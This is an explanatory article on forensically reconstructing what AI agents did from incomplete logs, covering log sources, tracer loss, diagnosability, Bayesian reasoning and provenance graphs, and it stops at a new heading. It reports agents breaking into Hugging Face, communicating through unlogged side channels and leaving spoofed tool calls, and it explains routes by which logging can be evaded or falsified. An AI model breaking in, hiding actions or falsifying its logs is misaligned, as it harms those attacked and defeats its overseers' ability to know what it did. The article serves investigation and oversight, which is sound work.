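# Reconstructing what AI agents did from incomplete logs

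## What does an agent's log record, and what does it leave out?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can choose actions, such as running a command, opening a web page, editing a file or sending a message, and carry them out through tools. Most agents leave some log, but it is seldom complete. Anyone who later needs to know what the agent did, such as a company investigating a break-in or a developer looking for the cause of a fault, has to infer the rest from the records that survive. A reconstruction is the resulting account of which actions occurred, in what order and who took them. The methods come mostly from digital forensics, which recovers evidence from computers, and from system auditing, which records what programs do while they run.

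In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reviewed about 1,300 records of those agents' work. Many of the records were millions of words long, and most appeared to lack a small part of the agent's activity.

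### From prompt to tool call to result

The software around the model, called the harness, passes the model its inputs, runs its tool calls and usually writes the log. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a loop that takes a user's input and has the model generate either tool calls or a reply. An agent might make hundreds of tool calls while handling a single request, according to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

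OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines and talk to through messaging apps. Suppose its owner asks it over Telegram for a reminder tomorrow morning. OpenClaw's central process receives the message, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, memory files, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far, and sends the prompt to a language model. The model responds with a tool call, which contains the name of a tool, its arguments and a unique identifier. Because the model only produces text, the request has no effect outside the conversation until the harness executes the call. The harness then returns the output to the model, which either requests another call or writes the reply that the owner reads. The transcript is the saved sequence of inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and results.

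An investigator cannot work out which tool calls an agent made from the request alone. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) found that OpenClaw could respond to the same reminder request by creating a scheduled job or by editing a file of periodic duties, depending on what else was in the model's prompt. An investigator therefore cannot rerun the request and assume the agent did the same thing the first time.

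### Five places where a record may exist

A tool call can leave traces in the agent's transcript and in several other places. In forensic and auditing work, each of these places is called a vantage point.

| Vantage point | What its records usually contain | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts, replies, requested tool calls, and the results that the harness sends back | Effects of a command beyond the output it returned; anything that runs without a call to the model |
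| Harness transcript | The same exchange as the harness handled it, with errors and timings | Events outside the harness; reasoning that the provider withheld |
| Operating system | Programs started, files opened and connections made, by any process | The request behind an event, and often its meaning |
| Network | Addresses contacted, times and volumes | The contents of encrypted traffic; everything that stayed on the machine |
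| Outside service | Requests that arrived and what the service did with them | Which agent sent a request, where several share an account |

Logs from the same provider can differ greatly in how much they record. Anthropic's Compliance API lets business customers retrieve records for audits. For the agent sessions it covers, it returns a consolidated transcript with prompts, replies, tool activity, user identity and timestamps, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*. An export of the company's audit log goes back only 180 days and identifies chats without including their titles or content, according to Anthropic's *Access audit logs*.

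Operating system records have the widest reach, because a program must go through the kernel, the core of the system, to access a file or open a connection. But they reveal little about what an action means. *WOOTdroid* (Althaus, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an Android app sending a text message. A tracer that logs system calls (a program's requests to the kernel) records a generic operation on a device file with a block of binary data attached. The phone number, message text and function name do not appear in readable form. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that whether an agent's addition to the system's job schedule is harmless or malicious depends on the request that prompted it, which travelled to the model inside an encrypted connection. Ordinary system tracers can link the change to the agent's process, but they treat a whole session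 as one source, so they can't show which exchange with the model led to the change.

Encryption also limits what network records show. Gruber and Hilgert cite a forensic study of AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for running several agents together, in which Walker and colleagues captured the traffic to OpenAI's servers. The captures showed that connections took place, but the messages were unreadable. *AgentSight* (2025) describes a tool that avoids this problem by intercepting the traffic on the agent's own machine. The tool also monitors system calls, so an analyst can compare the stated intent with the system's actions.

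Records held by outside services matter most when the agent's owner has lost its own records or never had any. In the July 2026 case, the cache of a package repository, a server from which agents fetched software, still held about 1.2 million entries written by agents, mostly fragments of files.

### The evidence that OpenClaw leaves on disk

Gruber and Hilgert's study of OpenClaw is the most detailed published account of what a harness keeps. They read the source code to find where the program might store data. Then they installed version 2026.2.2-3 on a virtual Linux machine and performed one action at a time, copying the disk before and after each. They compared consecutive copies to find which files each action had created, deleted, renamed or changed, and checked the files' contents against what they had typed. They examined only files on disk, not working memory or network traffic.

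Nearly all the evidence is in one hidden folder, `.openclaw`, in the user's home directory. An index file lists the sessions, and each session has its own transcript file. Each line of a transcript is a record with its own identifier and its parent's. Other files hold scheduled jobs and their run history, a register of subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts for part of a task), the agent's memory, and old copies of the configuration, from which an investigator can estimate which settings applied at a given time. The runtime log is outside this folder, in the system's temporary directory.

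Each tool execution appears in the transcript as a call and a result. The call is in the model's message and includes the tool's name, the arguments and an identifier. The result is in a later message and repeats the identifier, along with the output, an error flag and a timestamp. For shell commands, there may also be a duration and an exit code, the number by which a program reports success or failure. Matching calls to results by identifier matters because a call alone shows only that the model requested something. The result adds the harness's record of what came back.

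The runtime log can be used to check the session transcript because it separately records the start and end of each tool execution, with the same identifiers. If a call appears in the runtime log but not in the transcript, Gruber and Hilgert treat this as a possible sign that someone tampered with the transcript. Their findings also suggest several innocent explanations to exclude first. A subagent writes to a separate transcript, and a scheduled job may run in an isolated session with its own file. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw renames the transcript and removes it from the index without erasing it, so an examiner who works only from the index will miss it.

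A mismatch in the other direction, where a call appears only in the transcript, means much less. OpenClaw deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours when the logger starts up or its settings change, so this mismatch is expected for calls more than a day old. An owner who restarts the assistant after an incident may therefore delete the log needed to check the transcript. Agreement between the two files is modest evidence of honesty, since one program writes both, on a disk that the agent can reach through its shell tool unless the owner has confined it.

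These details go out of date quickly. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, session state is stored in a separate database for each agent, so an examiner with a newer installation needs to look in different places. Other agent systems may not leave comparable files. The AutoGen study recovered no structured record of tool calls, partly because AutoGen had dropped its runtime logging. Gruber and Hilgert argue that it was also because the researchers had not treated such records as a category of evidence to look for.

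### Why actions go missing from the record

Sometimes an agent's activity is missing from the logs because nobody built a way to record it there. The version of Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* archived in March 2026 warned that the activity of Cowork, its agent for office work, did not appear in audit logs, the Compliance API or data exports. The conversation history stayed on users' own computers. Anthropic has since extended the Compliance API to Cowork and to its coding agent, Claude Code, in a beta that still excludes Claude Code on the web and sessions run through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Cowork also has a separate telemetry feed, but Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* notes that no data flows until an administrator configures a destination for it. A customer who sets up the feed only after an incident will therefore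 have no telemetry from that incident.

Existing records can also have smaller gaps of this kind. For example, OpenClaw masks passwords and similar secrets before it writes logs or transcripts. This is sensible, but it can leave an investigator unable to tell which of two keys an agent used.

Other events reach the recorder but are lost there. Kernel tracers hold events in a buffer until another program reads them. When events arrive faster than that program can read them, the tracer drops or overwrites some, even when there is no attack. *Ellipsis* (2022) reports a test of Linux Audit, the standard Linux auditing system, on the control software of a small drone. Its 50,000-entry buffer overflowed and events were lost at every task rate above 100 cycles a second.

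Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, measured the loss against known totals. They made a machine accept 50,000 web connections, write 50,000 files and start a trivial program 50,000 times, and counted how many of these events each tracing system had captured. The loss is

$$\text{log loss} = \left(1 - \frac{n_{\text{traced}}}{n_{\text{expected}}}\right) \times 100\%.$$

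Four of the systems build a provenance graph, a record of which process accessed which file or connection. They lost 90 to 100 percent of events in most workloads. CamFlow, one of the four, lost none in the workload that started programs and about 95 percent in the other two. A fifth system, eAudit, writes a plain stream of events without building a graph and lost none in any workload.

These figures come from deliberate bursts of activity, with each tool on its default settings. They apply when an agent compiles a large program or copies thousands of files, but they don't represent the overall loss rate for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model to reply.

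Tracers also lose events in ordinary use. Althaus and colleagues ran their own tracer alongside ftrace, the standard Linux tracer, on Android phones while a script fed 1,000 random inputs to each of 100 popular apps. Of the events that at least one tracer recorded, ftrace missed 37.75 percent on average and their own tool missed 4.27 percent. These percentages are minimums, because they don't count events that both tracers missed.

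Sampling has a similar effect by design. Some forensic tools save the state of the file system at intervals and infer activity from the differences. Houssel and colleagues point out that if an attacker changes a file and restores it between two snapshots, the snapshots will show no difference.

Expiry is easier to reason about because a timer deletes records regardless of their content. Besides the 24-hour limit on its runtime logs, the OpenClaw version in the study could remove entries from its subagent register an hour after creating them. Storage maintenance in current versions can delete old session records once they exceed a disk budget, so how long a record lasts depends on how much the agent has done since.

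Test agents commonly run in containers, isolated environments that an operator can discard and restart, and a reset can erase part of the log. Wijk and colleagues attribute part of the missing activity in their transcripts to container resets, which wiped the most recent work. If something the agent did led to the reset, the lost records are the ones an investigator most wants.

Agents can also act through side channels, which are unrecorded routes. In the same incident, some agents exchanged files through an external service and Hugging Face datasets, and none of that traffic was in the message archive the investigators received.

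An agent can also set up work that something else performs. Bao and colleagues describe an agent that writes a script and adds an entry to the operating system's job schedule. An hour later, when the agent may no longer be running, the system's scheduler starts the script, which opens a network connection. The harness transcript records the scheduling but nothing after it. A system-level tracer can capture the later events, but the process that caused them descends from the scheduler rather than from the agent. A tracer that follows only the agent's own processes, or that matches events to model output by closeness in time, therefore fails to connect those events to the agent. OpenClaw's built-in scheduler keeps a history of its runs, but an agent with a shell tool can use the system's scheduler instead.

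A log can also contain false entries, which don't look like gaps. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 percent of their transcripts contained spoofed tool calls, where the transcript showed one command but a different one ran. The spoofed calls they found were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Kernel records can be falsified in a similar way. Many tracers copy a system call's arguments, such as a file name, when the call begins. A hostile program can then change the name in its own memory before the kernel acts on it, so the log shows a harmless file while the kernel opens another. Houssel and colleagues found that 282 of the 407 system calls in a recent Linux version (69 percent) take at least one argument of the type vulnerable to this.

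### What happened, in what order, by whom and why

A log can answer one of these questions without answering the others. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on recording agent behaviour, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between what happened, what influenced an outcome and what evidence supports it. They also found that few of the systems they surveyed had any reported protection against later changes to their traces.

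"What" is usually the easiest of the four questions to answer. A matched call and result, with an exit code, is good evidence that a command ran and how it ended. It is weaker evidence of the command's effect, which depends on what the tool does internally. OpenClaw's session records may name the tools available to the model, but they don't preserve the tools' code. For similar reasons, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep system documentation and information about an agent's tools for investigators, as well as activity logs.

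The order of records is easy to recover within one OpenClaw session, because each record points to its parent, but ordering records from different sessions or machines depends on clocks. The transcripts from the July incident had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate when each action happened. Even on a single phone, Althaus and colleagues had to align the timestamps from two tracers before comparing them, because one recorded the time of day and the other the time since the phone started.

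It is harder to establish who performed an action, and the labels in a log can mislead. When OpenClaw's main agent delegates a task, the instruction appears in the subagent's transcript under the role "user", as though a person had typed it. An investigator has to follow the session identifiers back to the parent to discover that the instruction came from the main agent. A person's edit can also be mistaken for the agent's. Owners can edit the agent's memory files directly, without going through its tools, so a change with no matching tool call may be a person's doing. The evidence is better for Telegram messages, because the transcript preserves the sender's name and account number.

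To explain why an agent acted, an investigator can often trace a plausible chain in the transcript from a user's message through the model's reasoning text to a tool call. Gruber and Hilgert use such chains to sort actions into those the user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those it initiated itself, and those that remain indeterminate. But the reasoning text is frequently a summary that the model provider chose to release, and OpenClaw does not keep the exact prompt that the model received at each step. Memory files may have changed since, and in long sessions the harness replaces earlier conversation with a summary. An investigator can therefore know exactly which command ran and when, but be unable to establish what the model's prompt contained when it generated that command.

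## When can an unrecorded action be inferred at all?

Suppose an agent's log has two entries, one for reading a file of credentials and one for writing a report. The agent may have done only these two things, or it may also have sent a credential to an outside server in between, over a route that nobody was recording. Both histories leave the same log, so an analyst cannot tell from the log alone which one happened.

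Now suppose that every send causes the outside server to email a receipt, and that the log covers the mailbox where receipts arrive.

| What the agent did | Log without receipts | Log that includes receipts |
|---|---|---|
| Read, write | Read, write | Read, write |
| Read, send, write | Read, write | Read, write, receipt |

The log still has no entry for the send, but it now contains a receipt in one history and not in the other. This shows whether a send occurred only if every send produces a receipt and nothing else does. If some sends produce no receipt, a receipt still proves that a send occurred, but a missing receipt doesn't prove that nothing was sent. If several agents share the mailbox, a receipt shows that one of them sent something but not which one.

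### Diagnosability and opacity

Engineers have faced this problem in machines with faults that no sensor detects. They model such a machine as a discrete-event system, a set of possible events with rules about which events can follow which. Sampath and colleagues gave the standard definition of diagnosability in 1995. Informally, a system is diagnosable if an observer can identify that a fault has occurred within a bounded number of further events (*Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems*, 2023). The fault is unobservable by assumption, because diagnosis would otherwise be trivial (*Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems*, 2019).

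Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes, proves that the definition comes down to comparing pairs of histories. Write $\mathrm{obs}(u)$ for the record that a history $u$ leaves behind. An unrecorded action is diagnosable with delay $D$ if

$$\mathrm{obs}(u) \neq \mathrm{obs}(v)$$

for every possible history $u$ in which the action occurred at least $D$ steps before the end, and every possible history $v$ in which it did not occur. One pair with matching records is enough to break the condition. Without receipts, "read, write" and "read, send, write" are such a pair. With receipts, the send is diagnosable with a delay of two steps, the write and the receipt. An investigator who copies the log before the receipt arrives is still unable to tell.

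The bound on the delay matters in practice. Bollig describes a system in which a visible sign eventually follows every fault, but the wait can be arbitrarily long. A finite log from that system can confirm that a fault occurred but can never rule one out, because the sign might still be to come. The theory also usually assumes that the system always has a next event and can't run forever on unobservable events alone. Agents can violate both assumptions. A session may end immediately after an unlogged action, and a script started by an agent may run indefinitely without writing to any log.

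A count of the steps taken can reveal an action that was not itself recorded. The observer in Bollig's notes counts steps, so an unobservable event that occupies its own step shows up as a blank. A harness leaves no blank line for an action it did not handle, which is why the two histories above look identical. But if an outside service numbers each account's requests, and the agent's log has requests 14, 15 and 17, an investigator knows that request 16 existed without knowing what was in it. *Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems* uses a separate term, isolatable, for systems in which the observer can also identify the type of fault. The gap in the numbering meets only the weaker standard of showing that an event occurred.

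Opacity is the opposite of diagnosability, and designers want it when they need to protect a secret. A system is opaque if, for every history that contains the secret event, there is another that lacks the event but leaves the same record. An observer can then never know that the event occurred, but may sometimes know that it didn't. Many systems are neither diagnosable nor opaque. If some sends produce receipts and others never do, investigators can prove that some sends happened, but they can never show from the log that an agent sent nothing.

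Having more than one observer can help. Bollig defines a version of diagnosability for several observers, which requires that at least one of them can detect the fault from its own record. Pooling the observers' records can sometimes reveal more than any one record does. Suppose the harness log lists five requests to a package server, while the server's log lists six from the same agent. Comparing the logs reveals a request that the harness did not record, even though neither log looks odd by itself.

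Given a complete model of a system, a computer can check for diagnosability with a fixed delay in time that grows polynomially with the model's size. The original 1995 method took exponential time, according to *A unified concurrent-composition method to state/event inference and concealment in discrete-event systems* (2021). Checking for opacity is harder because it is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for problems in that class.

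For AI agents, the bigger obstacle is modeling the system, because the model has to include everything the system could do. An agent with a shell tool can do almost anything the operating system permits. A realistic model will therefore nearly always contain some way of acting that leaves no distinctive trace, and strict proof will be possible only for particular actions or tightly confined agents.

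### How probable is each history?

When several histories fit the record, an investigator can still ask how probable each one is. Suppose that, before looking at any other evidence, an investigator puts the probability that the agent sent the credential off-log at 1 percent. Someone outside the company then uses the credential. The investigator estimates that outside use is 50 percent likely if the agent sent the credential, and 0.1 percent likely if it did not, since the credential might have leaked in another way. Bayes' rule gives

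$$P(\text{sent} \mid \text{used}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.001} = \frac{0.005}{0.00599} \approx 0.83.$$

In *Probabilistic reasoning for digital forensics*, Gladyshev teaches this calculation as a procedure on a list of possible outcomes. The investigator gives each outcome a probability, sets those that conflict with the evidence to zero, and scales up the rest until they add up to 1. Here there are four possible histories: the agent sent the credential and someone used it (0.5 percent), the agent sent it and nobody used it (0.5 percent), the agent did not send it but someone used it (0.099 percent), and neither happened (98.901 percent). Someone outside did use the credential, so the two histories in which nobody used it are set to zero. The remaining two add up to 0.599 percent, and the agent sent the credential in the one with 0.5 percent, so the probability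 that the agent sent it is about 83 percent.

The answer depends heavily on the 1 percent that went in, which is called the prior.

| Probability of a send before the evidence | After outside use | If no outside use follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4.8% | 0.005% |
| 0.1% | 33% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 83% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 98% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 99.8% | 33% |

In every row, outside use is 500 times as likely with a send as without one, so it multiplies the odds of a send by 500. Two investigators who agree on every fact can still reach very different conclusions if one starts from a prior of 1 in 100 and the other from 1 in 10,000. Hearing nothing further is much weaker evidence. It only halves a small prior, because the investigator estimates that half of the credentials sent would not lead to any outside use.

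The 0.1 percent estimate needs as much scrutiny as the prior, because it has to cover every other explanation, including theft by a person, a leak by a different agent, and any route the investigator has not thought of. If the credential was also in a shared folder, and the probability of outside use without a send was really 1 percent, the result falls from 83 percent to 34 percent. Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2026) raise a related problem with expert evidence in court. They criticise a clause in the forensic standard ISO 21043-4 that lets experts make definitive statements when they judge the alternatives impossible. They argue that ruling out the hypotheses an expert considered is logically separate from dealing with the ones the expert did not consider.

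Another easy mistake is to count the same evidence twice. If two monitoring systems report the same outside login, the second report adds almost no evidence about whether the agent sent the credential. Treating the reports as independent would multiply the odds by 500 again and raise the probability from 83 percent to 99.96 percent.

### Facts that narrow the possible histories

Investigators can rule out many possible histories before assigning any probabilities, for example by comparing copies of a system's state from before and after an incident. If a file is missing from Monday's disk copy but present in Tuesday's, something created it in between, so any history without such an action is wrong.

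Causal order also limits when an unrecorded action could have happened. An agent can't send a file's contents before it has obtained them. If it first read the file at 10:00 and a receipt for the send arrived at 10:05, it sent the contents between those times, even though no log recorded exactly when.

Most actions also have preconditions, things that must be true before the action is possible. *From Clues to Causal Chains* (Hornung and Gruber, 2026) gives the example of an illegal file on a disk, which could have come from an email attachment, a USB stick or a hidden website reached through the Tor browser. Each route requires earlier steps, such as receiving the email, inserting the stick or installing Tor, and those steps can leave traces of their own. Hornung and Gruber treat reconstruction as a planning problem, in which software searches for a sequence of events that leads from the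 starting state to the final one, satisfies every precondition and accounts for the traces found. So far they have modelled only simple examples.

Preconditions can also prove that an action took place, even if its direct effects have since disappeared. Suppose an agent must unlock a vault to copy a key from it, nothing else unlocks the vault, and the agent locks it again afterwards. The copied key proves that the agent unlocked the vault, although the vault is now locked. *Evidential Relevance and Expressiveness of Digital Traces* (Gruber, 2024) works through a small program with this structure to show what an earlier method by Andreas Dewald missed. Dewald's method looked only for characteristic evidence, meaning traces that one action leaves directly and no other action leaves.

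Gruber, Humml and colleagues (2023) replaced characteristic evidence with two broader definitions:

- Sufficient evidence of an action is anything whose presence guarantees that the action occurred.
- Necessary evidence is anything that is always present once the action has occurred, so that its absence proves the action did not occur.

In the example at the start of this section, a receipt is sufficient evidence of a send if only a send can produce one. It is also necessary evidence, meaning that its absence shows nothing was sent, if every send produces a receipt, nobody can delete it, and it has had time to arrive. If the agent has permission to empty the mailbox, a receipt is still sufficient evidence but no longer necessary. When an investigator can rely on neither kind of evidence, the action may or may not have happened, and Gruber treats this as a third answer alongside yes and no.

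Finding such evidence by logic requires a model of the system, but investigators can also look for it by experiment. Latzo (2021), in *Efficient Fingerprint Matching for Forensic Event Reconstruction*, ran events on a Linux server with common services such as WordPress and Docker, and calculated a characteristic fingerprint for each event from the log entries and system calls it produced. An investigator can then search for those fingerprints in other logs. A fingerprint is known to be distinctive only among the events the researcher compared, since an event outside that set might leave the same traces.

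### Working backwards from the final state

Gladyshev and Patel proposed a general method of reconstruction in 2004. They model the system as a finite-state machine, which lists all the states the system can be in and the events that move it from one state to another. The investigator works backward from the state in which the system was found, identifying which states could have come immediately before, and repeats this until reaching the known initial state. The investigator discards any path that conflicts with observations from witnesses or logs. The remaining paths are the possible histories.

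Their example is a dispute over an office printer, which James, Gladyshev and colleagues (2013) worked through again in *Analysis of Evidence using Formal Event Reconstruction*. Alice and Bob share the printer, and Alice claims never to have used it. The printer stores jobs in a list of slots, which are all empty at first. A new job goes into the first slot that does not hold a waiting job, and the printer prints the first waiting job in the list. After printing, it marks the slot as deleted but keeps the owner's name until another job overwrites it. Each user can have only one job waiting at a time. The investigator finds deleted jobs from Bob in the first two slots and nothing in the rest.

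Working backwards gives the following:

1. Just before the final state, one of Bob's two jobs was still waiting to print.
2. It was not the job in slot 2. If slot 1 had been free when Bob submitted that job, the printer would have put it there. If slot 1 had held a waiting job of Bob's, Bob could not have submitted another.
3. The last job to print was therefore the one in slot 1, and slot 2 already held a deleted job from Bob.
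4. That earlier job could only have gone into slot 2 while someone else's job was waiting in slot 1. Alice is the only other user.
5. Bob's last job then overwrote Alice's name.

In the shortest history that fits, Alice and Bob each submitted a job, the printer printed both, and then Bob submitted another, which it also printed. No trace of Alice's job survives, but every history that leads to the final state includes a job from her. James and colleagues reached the same result by computer. They converted the printer's rules and Alice's statement into two machines that accept sequences of events, then looked for a sequence that both machines accept and that ends in the observed state. None exists, so they concluded that Alice must be lying.

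How often Alice printed remains unknown, because the system could have gone through further rounds of printing and overwriting. The conclusion also depends on the model being accurate. If a visitor had printed from Alice's computer, or a fault allowed the printer to accept two jobs from one user, the same final state would prove nothing about Alice. An investigator who infers an AI agent's hidden action relies on similar assumptions about which agents had access and whether the software followed its documentation.

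The method also quickly becomes unmanageable as systems grow. James and colleagues could ignore all but two of the printer's slots, which left 25 combinations of slot contents, but a system with only 20 yes-or-no settings has over a million states. Gruber notes that the number of paths that never repeat a state can grow exponentially with the number of states. Newer approaches use model checkers, programs built to verify hardware and software designs, to check whether one particular action occurred without listing every path. This reduces the work, but somebody still has to write the model. Vague observations are a separate problem. James and colleagues show that if a witness saw only the first and last states, and every state can lead to every other, the witness's statement rules out nothing.

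### Matching a log to an expected process

When an activity follows a known routine, an investigator can notice that a step is missing from the log. Rogge-Solti et al. (2013) describe a hospital where staff always carried out a preassessment before treating a patient but sometimes did not document it. A treatment record with no preassessment record therefore suggests that staff did the preassessment but did not record it. Their technique adds the missing entry and uses past cases to estimate when the event took place.

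van der Aalst, Adriansyah and van Dongen, in *Replaying History on Process Models for Conformance Checking and Performance Analysis*, give a general method, called alignment. A program pairs each entry in a log with a step in a model of the process. Where the log has an entry that the model can't match, the program records a move in the log only. Where the model requires a step that the log lacks, it records a move in the model only. Under the standard scoring, a matched pair costs nothing and each unmatched move costs 1. The program then searches for the complete run of the model with the lowest total cost.

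The example is a company's procedure for reimbursement requests. Staff register a request, then examine it and check the ticket in either order, then decide. After that, they pay, reject the request or start the examination again. One log has only six entries, which the program aligns as follows.

| Log | Model |
|---|---|
| Register | Register |
| Examine | Examine |
| (missing) | Check ticket |
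| Decide | Decide |
| Restart | Restart |
| Examine | Examine |
| (missing) | Check ticket |
| (missing) | Decide |
| Reject | Reject |

The cost is 3, one for each inserted step. Van der Aalst and colleagues present this as the only match with the lowest cost. But their model allows the ticket check before or after the examination, so moving either check to the other side of its examination gives the same cost. The alignment is therefore evidence that two checks are missing from the log, but not of where each one belongs.

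The alignment with the lowest total penalty also may not be what happened. Staff may have skipped the ticket checks, and investigators can't tell a skipped step from an unrecorded one using the log alone. They can change the penalties to reflect how likely each error is. Staff at the hospital always did the preassessment, so it makes sense to treat a missing entry for it as a gap in the log. Errors in the model are harder to fix this way. When the same researchers aligned a log containing a restart with a simpler model without restarts, the program classed four genuine entries as deviations.

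Alignment suits the parts of an AI agent's activity that are controlled by fixed software. A harness that works as designed returns a result for every tool call it executes, so a call without a result is a clear gap in the log. The agent's own choices are much less regular. OpenClaw, for example, handled the same reminder in two different ways. A model that allowed every reasonable sequence of commands would seldom require any particular command, so it could seldom show that one was missing.

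### Inferring the goal from some of the actions

Knowing what an agent was trying to achieve helps an investigator work out which steps to look for. Goal recognition tries to infer the goal from the visible actions. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) did this with planning software, which finds sequences of actions that achieve a given goal. The software kept each candidate goal for which an optimal plan included the observed actions. This excluded the true goal whenever the agent took a detour.

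Their later version, in Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, gives each goal a probability. For each goal $G$, a planner calculates two costs. One, $c(G, O)$, is the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions $O$ in the right order. The other, $c(G, \text{not } O)$, is the cost of the cheapest plan that does not. The method assumes that

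$$\frac{P(O \mid G)}{P(\text{not } O \mid G)} = e^{-\beta\,[c(G,O) - c(G,\text{not } O)]},$$

where $\beta$ is a positive number that is larger when agents prefer cheap plans more strongly. Bayes' rule then turns these likelihoods and the priors into a probability for each goal.

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test, and the log shows that the agent read a credential file. Reading the file is a detour that adds two actions to the shortest plan for fixing the test, but it is unavoidable if the agent's goal is to send the credential elsewhere. With $\beta$ set to 1, the probability that the agent reads the file is about 12 percent under the assigned goal and 100 percent under the harmful one. If the prior probability of the harmful goal is 1 percent, the log entry raises it to about 8 percent, so an innocent detour is still far more probable.

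An example from Ramírez and Geffner shows how a partial record can mislead. An agent walks across a grid towards one of six destinations, labelled A to F, and takes an indirect route to E. After three steps, their method ranks A, B and C highest. After seven, it ranks C and D highest, and E stands out only by step 11. An investigator whose log stopped at step seven would have looked for unrecorded steps towards C or D instead of E.

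The method requires a list of candidate goals, complete knowledge of the starting state, and actions with predictable effects. It also assumes that more efficient plans are more likely, which is doubtful for an AI agent that repeats failed commands or explores without a clear plan. Knowing the goal doesn't establish that the agent took any particular step towards it, but investigators can search other records for the steps in the inferred plan.

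### Tracing where information came from

Provenance graphs connect actions through the data that passed between them. If one command produced a file and a later one read it, the graph links the first command to the file and the file to the later command. An investigator can follow these links backwards from a leaked document to find its possible sources, or forwards from a stolen credential to find everything it may have affected.

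*AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that builds such graphs from the logs of AI agents after the agents have finished. The program first extracts identifying strings from each tool result, such as file names, web addresses and storage identifiers. If the arguments of a later call contain one of these strings, it adds an exact link. It then collects weaker matches, such as shared search terms or table columns, as candidates. A language model reviews the draft graph and suggests changes, and the program accepts only those that refer to existing items and are consistent with the order of events. The program keeps exact links, candidates and the model's changes distinguishable, so an investigator can set the guesses aside.

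Tracing which calls use the results of earlier calls can reveal relationships that the order of a log hides, because related calls may be far apart and neighbouring calls may be unrelated. In one physics task, an agent calculated several quantities separately, combined them into a single constant, and used that constant in two later calculations.

A graph can also point to an unrecorded action when the log has no source for information the agent used. If an agent opens a file with a long random name that appears in no earlier result, prompt or instruction, it must have learned the name somewhere outside the log. A common name such as `config.json` would not be evidence of this, since the model could have guessed it. Exact links are also lost if an agent changes the form of the data, for example by encoding a credential before sending it.

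Graphs built from operating system records have a different weakness, which researchers call dependency explosion. The operating system records that a process read certain files and sent certain messages, but not which file influenced which message. To avoid missing a real connection, the tracer must assume that each message depends on everything the process read before it. A process that reads 50 files and then sends 20 messages produces 1,000 possible connections. If one file held a credential, all 20 messages become suspect, along with everything that any receiving program does afterwards. A long-running agent is an extreme case because one process may handle days of unrelated work. *An Empirical Study of Automatic Event Reconstruction Systems* (Jeyaraman and Atallah, 2006) found false-positive rates of up to 96 percent in such systems.

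Dividing the agent's activity by tool call would reduce false connections, but the log has to contain enough information to do it. Olegård, Axelsson and Li (2025) observe in *When is logging sufficient?* that little is known about what logs should contain to be useful in an investigation. Wu and colleagues have taken a first step towards a test set for AI agents by annotating 10 logs by hand with 234 correct links.

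### Estimating how many actions are missing

All these methods look for particular actions, whereas capture-recapture estimates how many actions are missing without identifying them. Ecologists use it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch a second batch later and see what share of it is marked. If a fifth of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a fifth of the population.

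Two independent logs of the same agent can serve as the two catches. Suppose that log A has 80 actions, log B has 60, and 48 actions appear in both. Log B captured 48 of the 80 actions in log A, or 60 percent. If it captured 60 percent of all the agent's actions too, its 60 entries imply a total of 100. In general, with $n_A$ and $n_B$ actions in the two logs and $m$ in both,

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A \times n_B}{m} = \frac{80 \times 60}{48} = 100.$$

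The two logs together contain $80 + 60 - 48 = 92$ different actions, so about 8 are in neither. Even when the assumptions hold, the estimated total has a standard error of about 4, which is large compared with an estimate of 8 missing actions.

The calculation assumes that the logs cover the same period, that an action's presence in one log does not affect its chance of appearing in the other, and that the analyst can recognise the same action in both. Missed matches raise the estimate. If the analyst fails to recognise 8 of the 48 shared actions, the overlap falls to 40 and the estimated total rises to 120.

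A more serious error arises when both logs tend to miss the same kinds of action. Suppose an agent performs 100 ordinary commands, each of which has a 90 percent chance of appearing in either log, and 100 actions through background scripts, each with a 10 percent chance. On average, each log will contain 100 actions, 90 of them ordinary and 10 from scripts. The overlap will be 81 ordinary commands and one script action, or 82 in all. The formula gives a total of

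$$\frac{100 \times 100}{82} \approx 122,$$

although the agent performed 200 actions. The two logs together contain 118, so the estimate implies that about 4 are missing when the true number is 82. The logs overlap heavily because both record ordinary commands well, and the formula treats that overlap as evidence that they record everything well.

Logs that tend to record different types of action cause the opposite error. If one mainly records file changes and the other mainly records network requests, few actions appear in both and the estimated total is too high. An analyst can reduce both errors by estimating each type of action separately, but only for types that appear in both logs.

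Two logs from the same harness will share most of their blind spots. If the agent in the first example had also sent 50 messages through a side channel that neither log covers, the counts would still be 80, 60 and 48. The estimate would still be 8 missing actions, but the true number would be about 58.

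## How accurate are reconstructions when the true answer is known?

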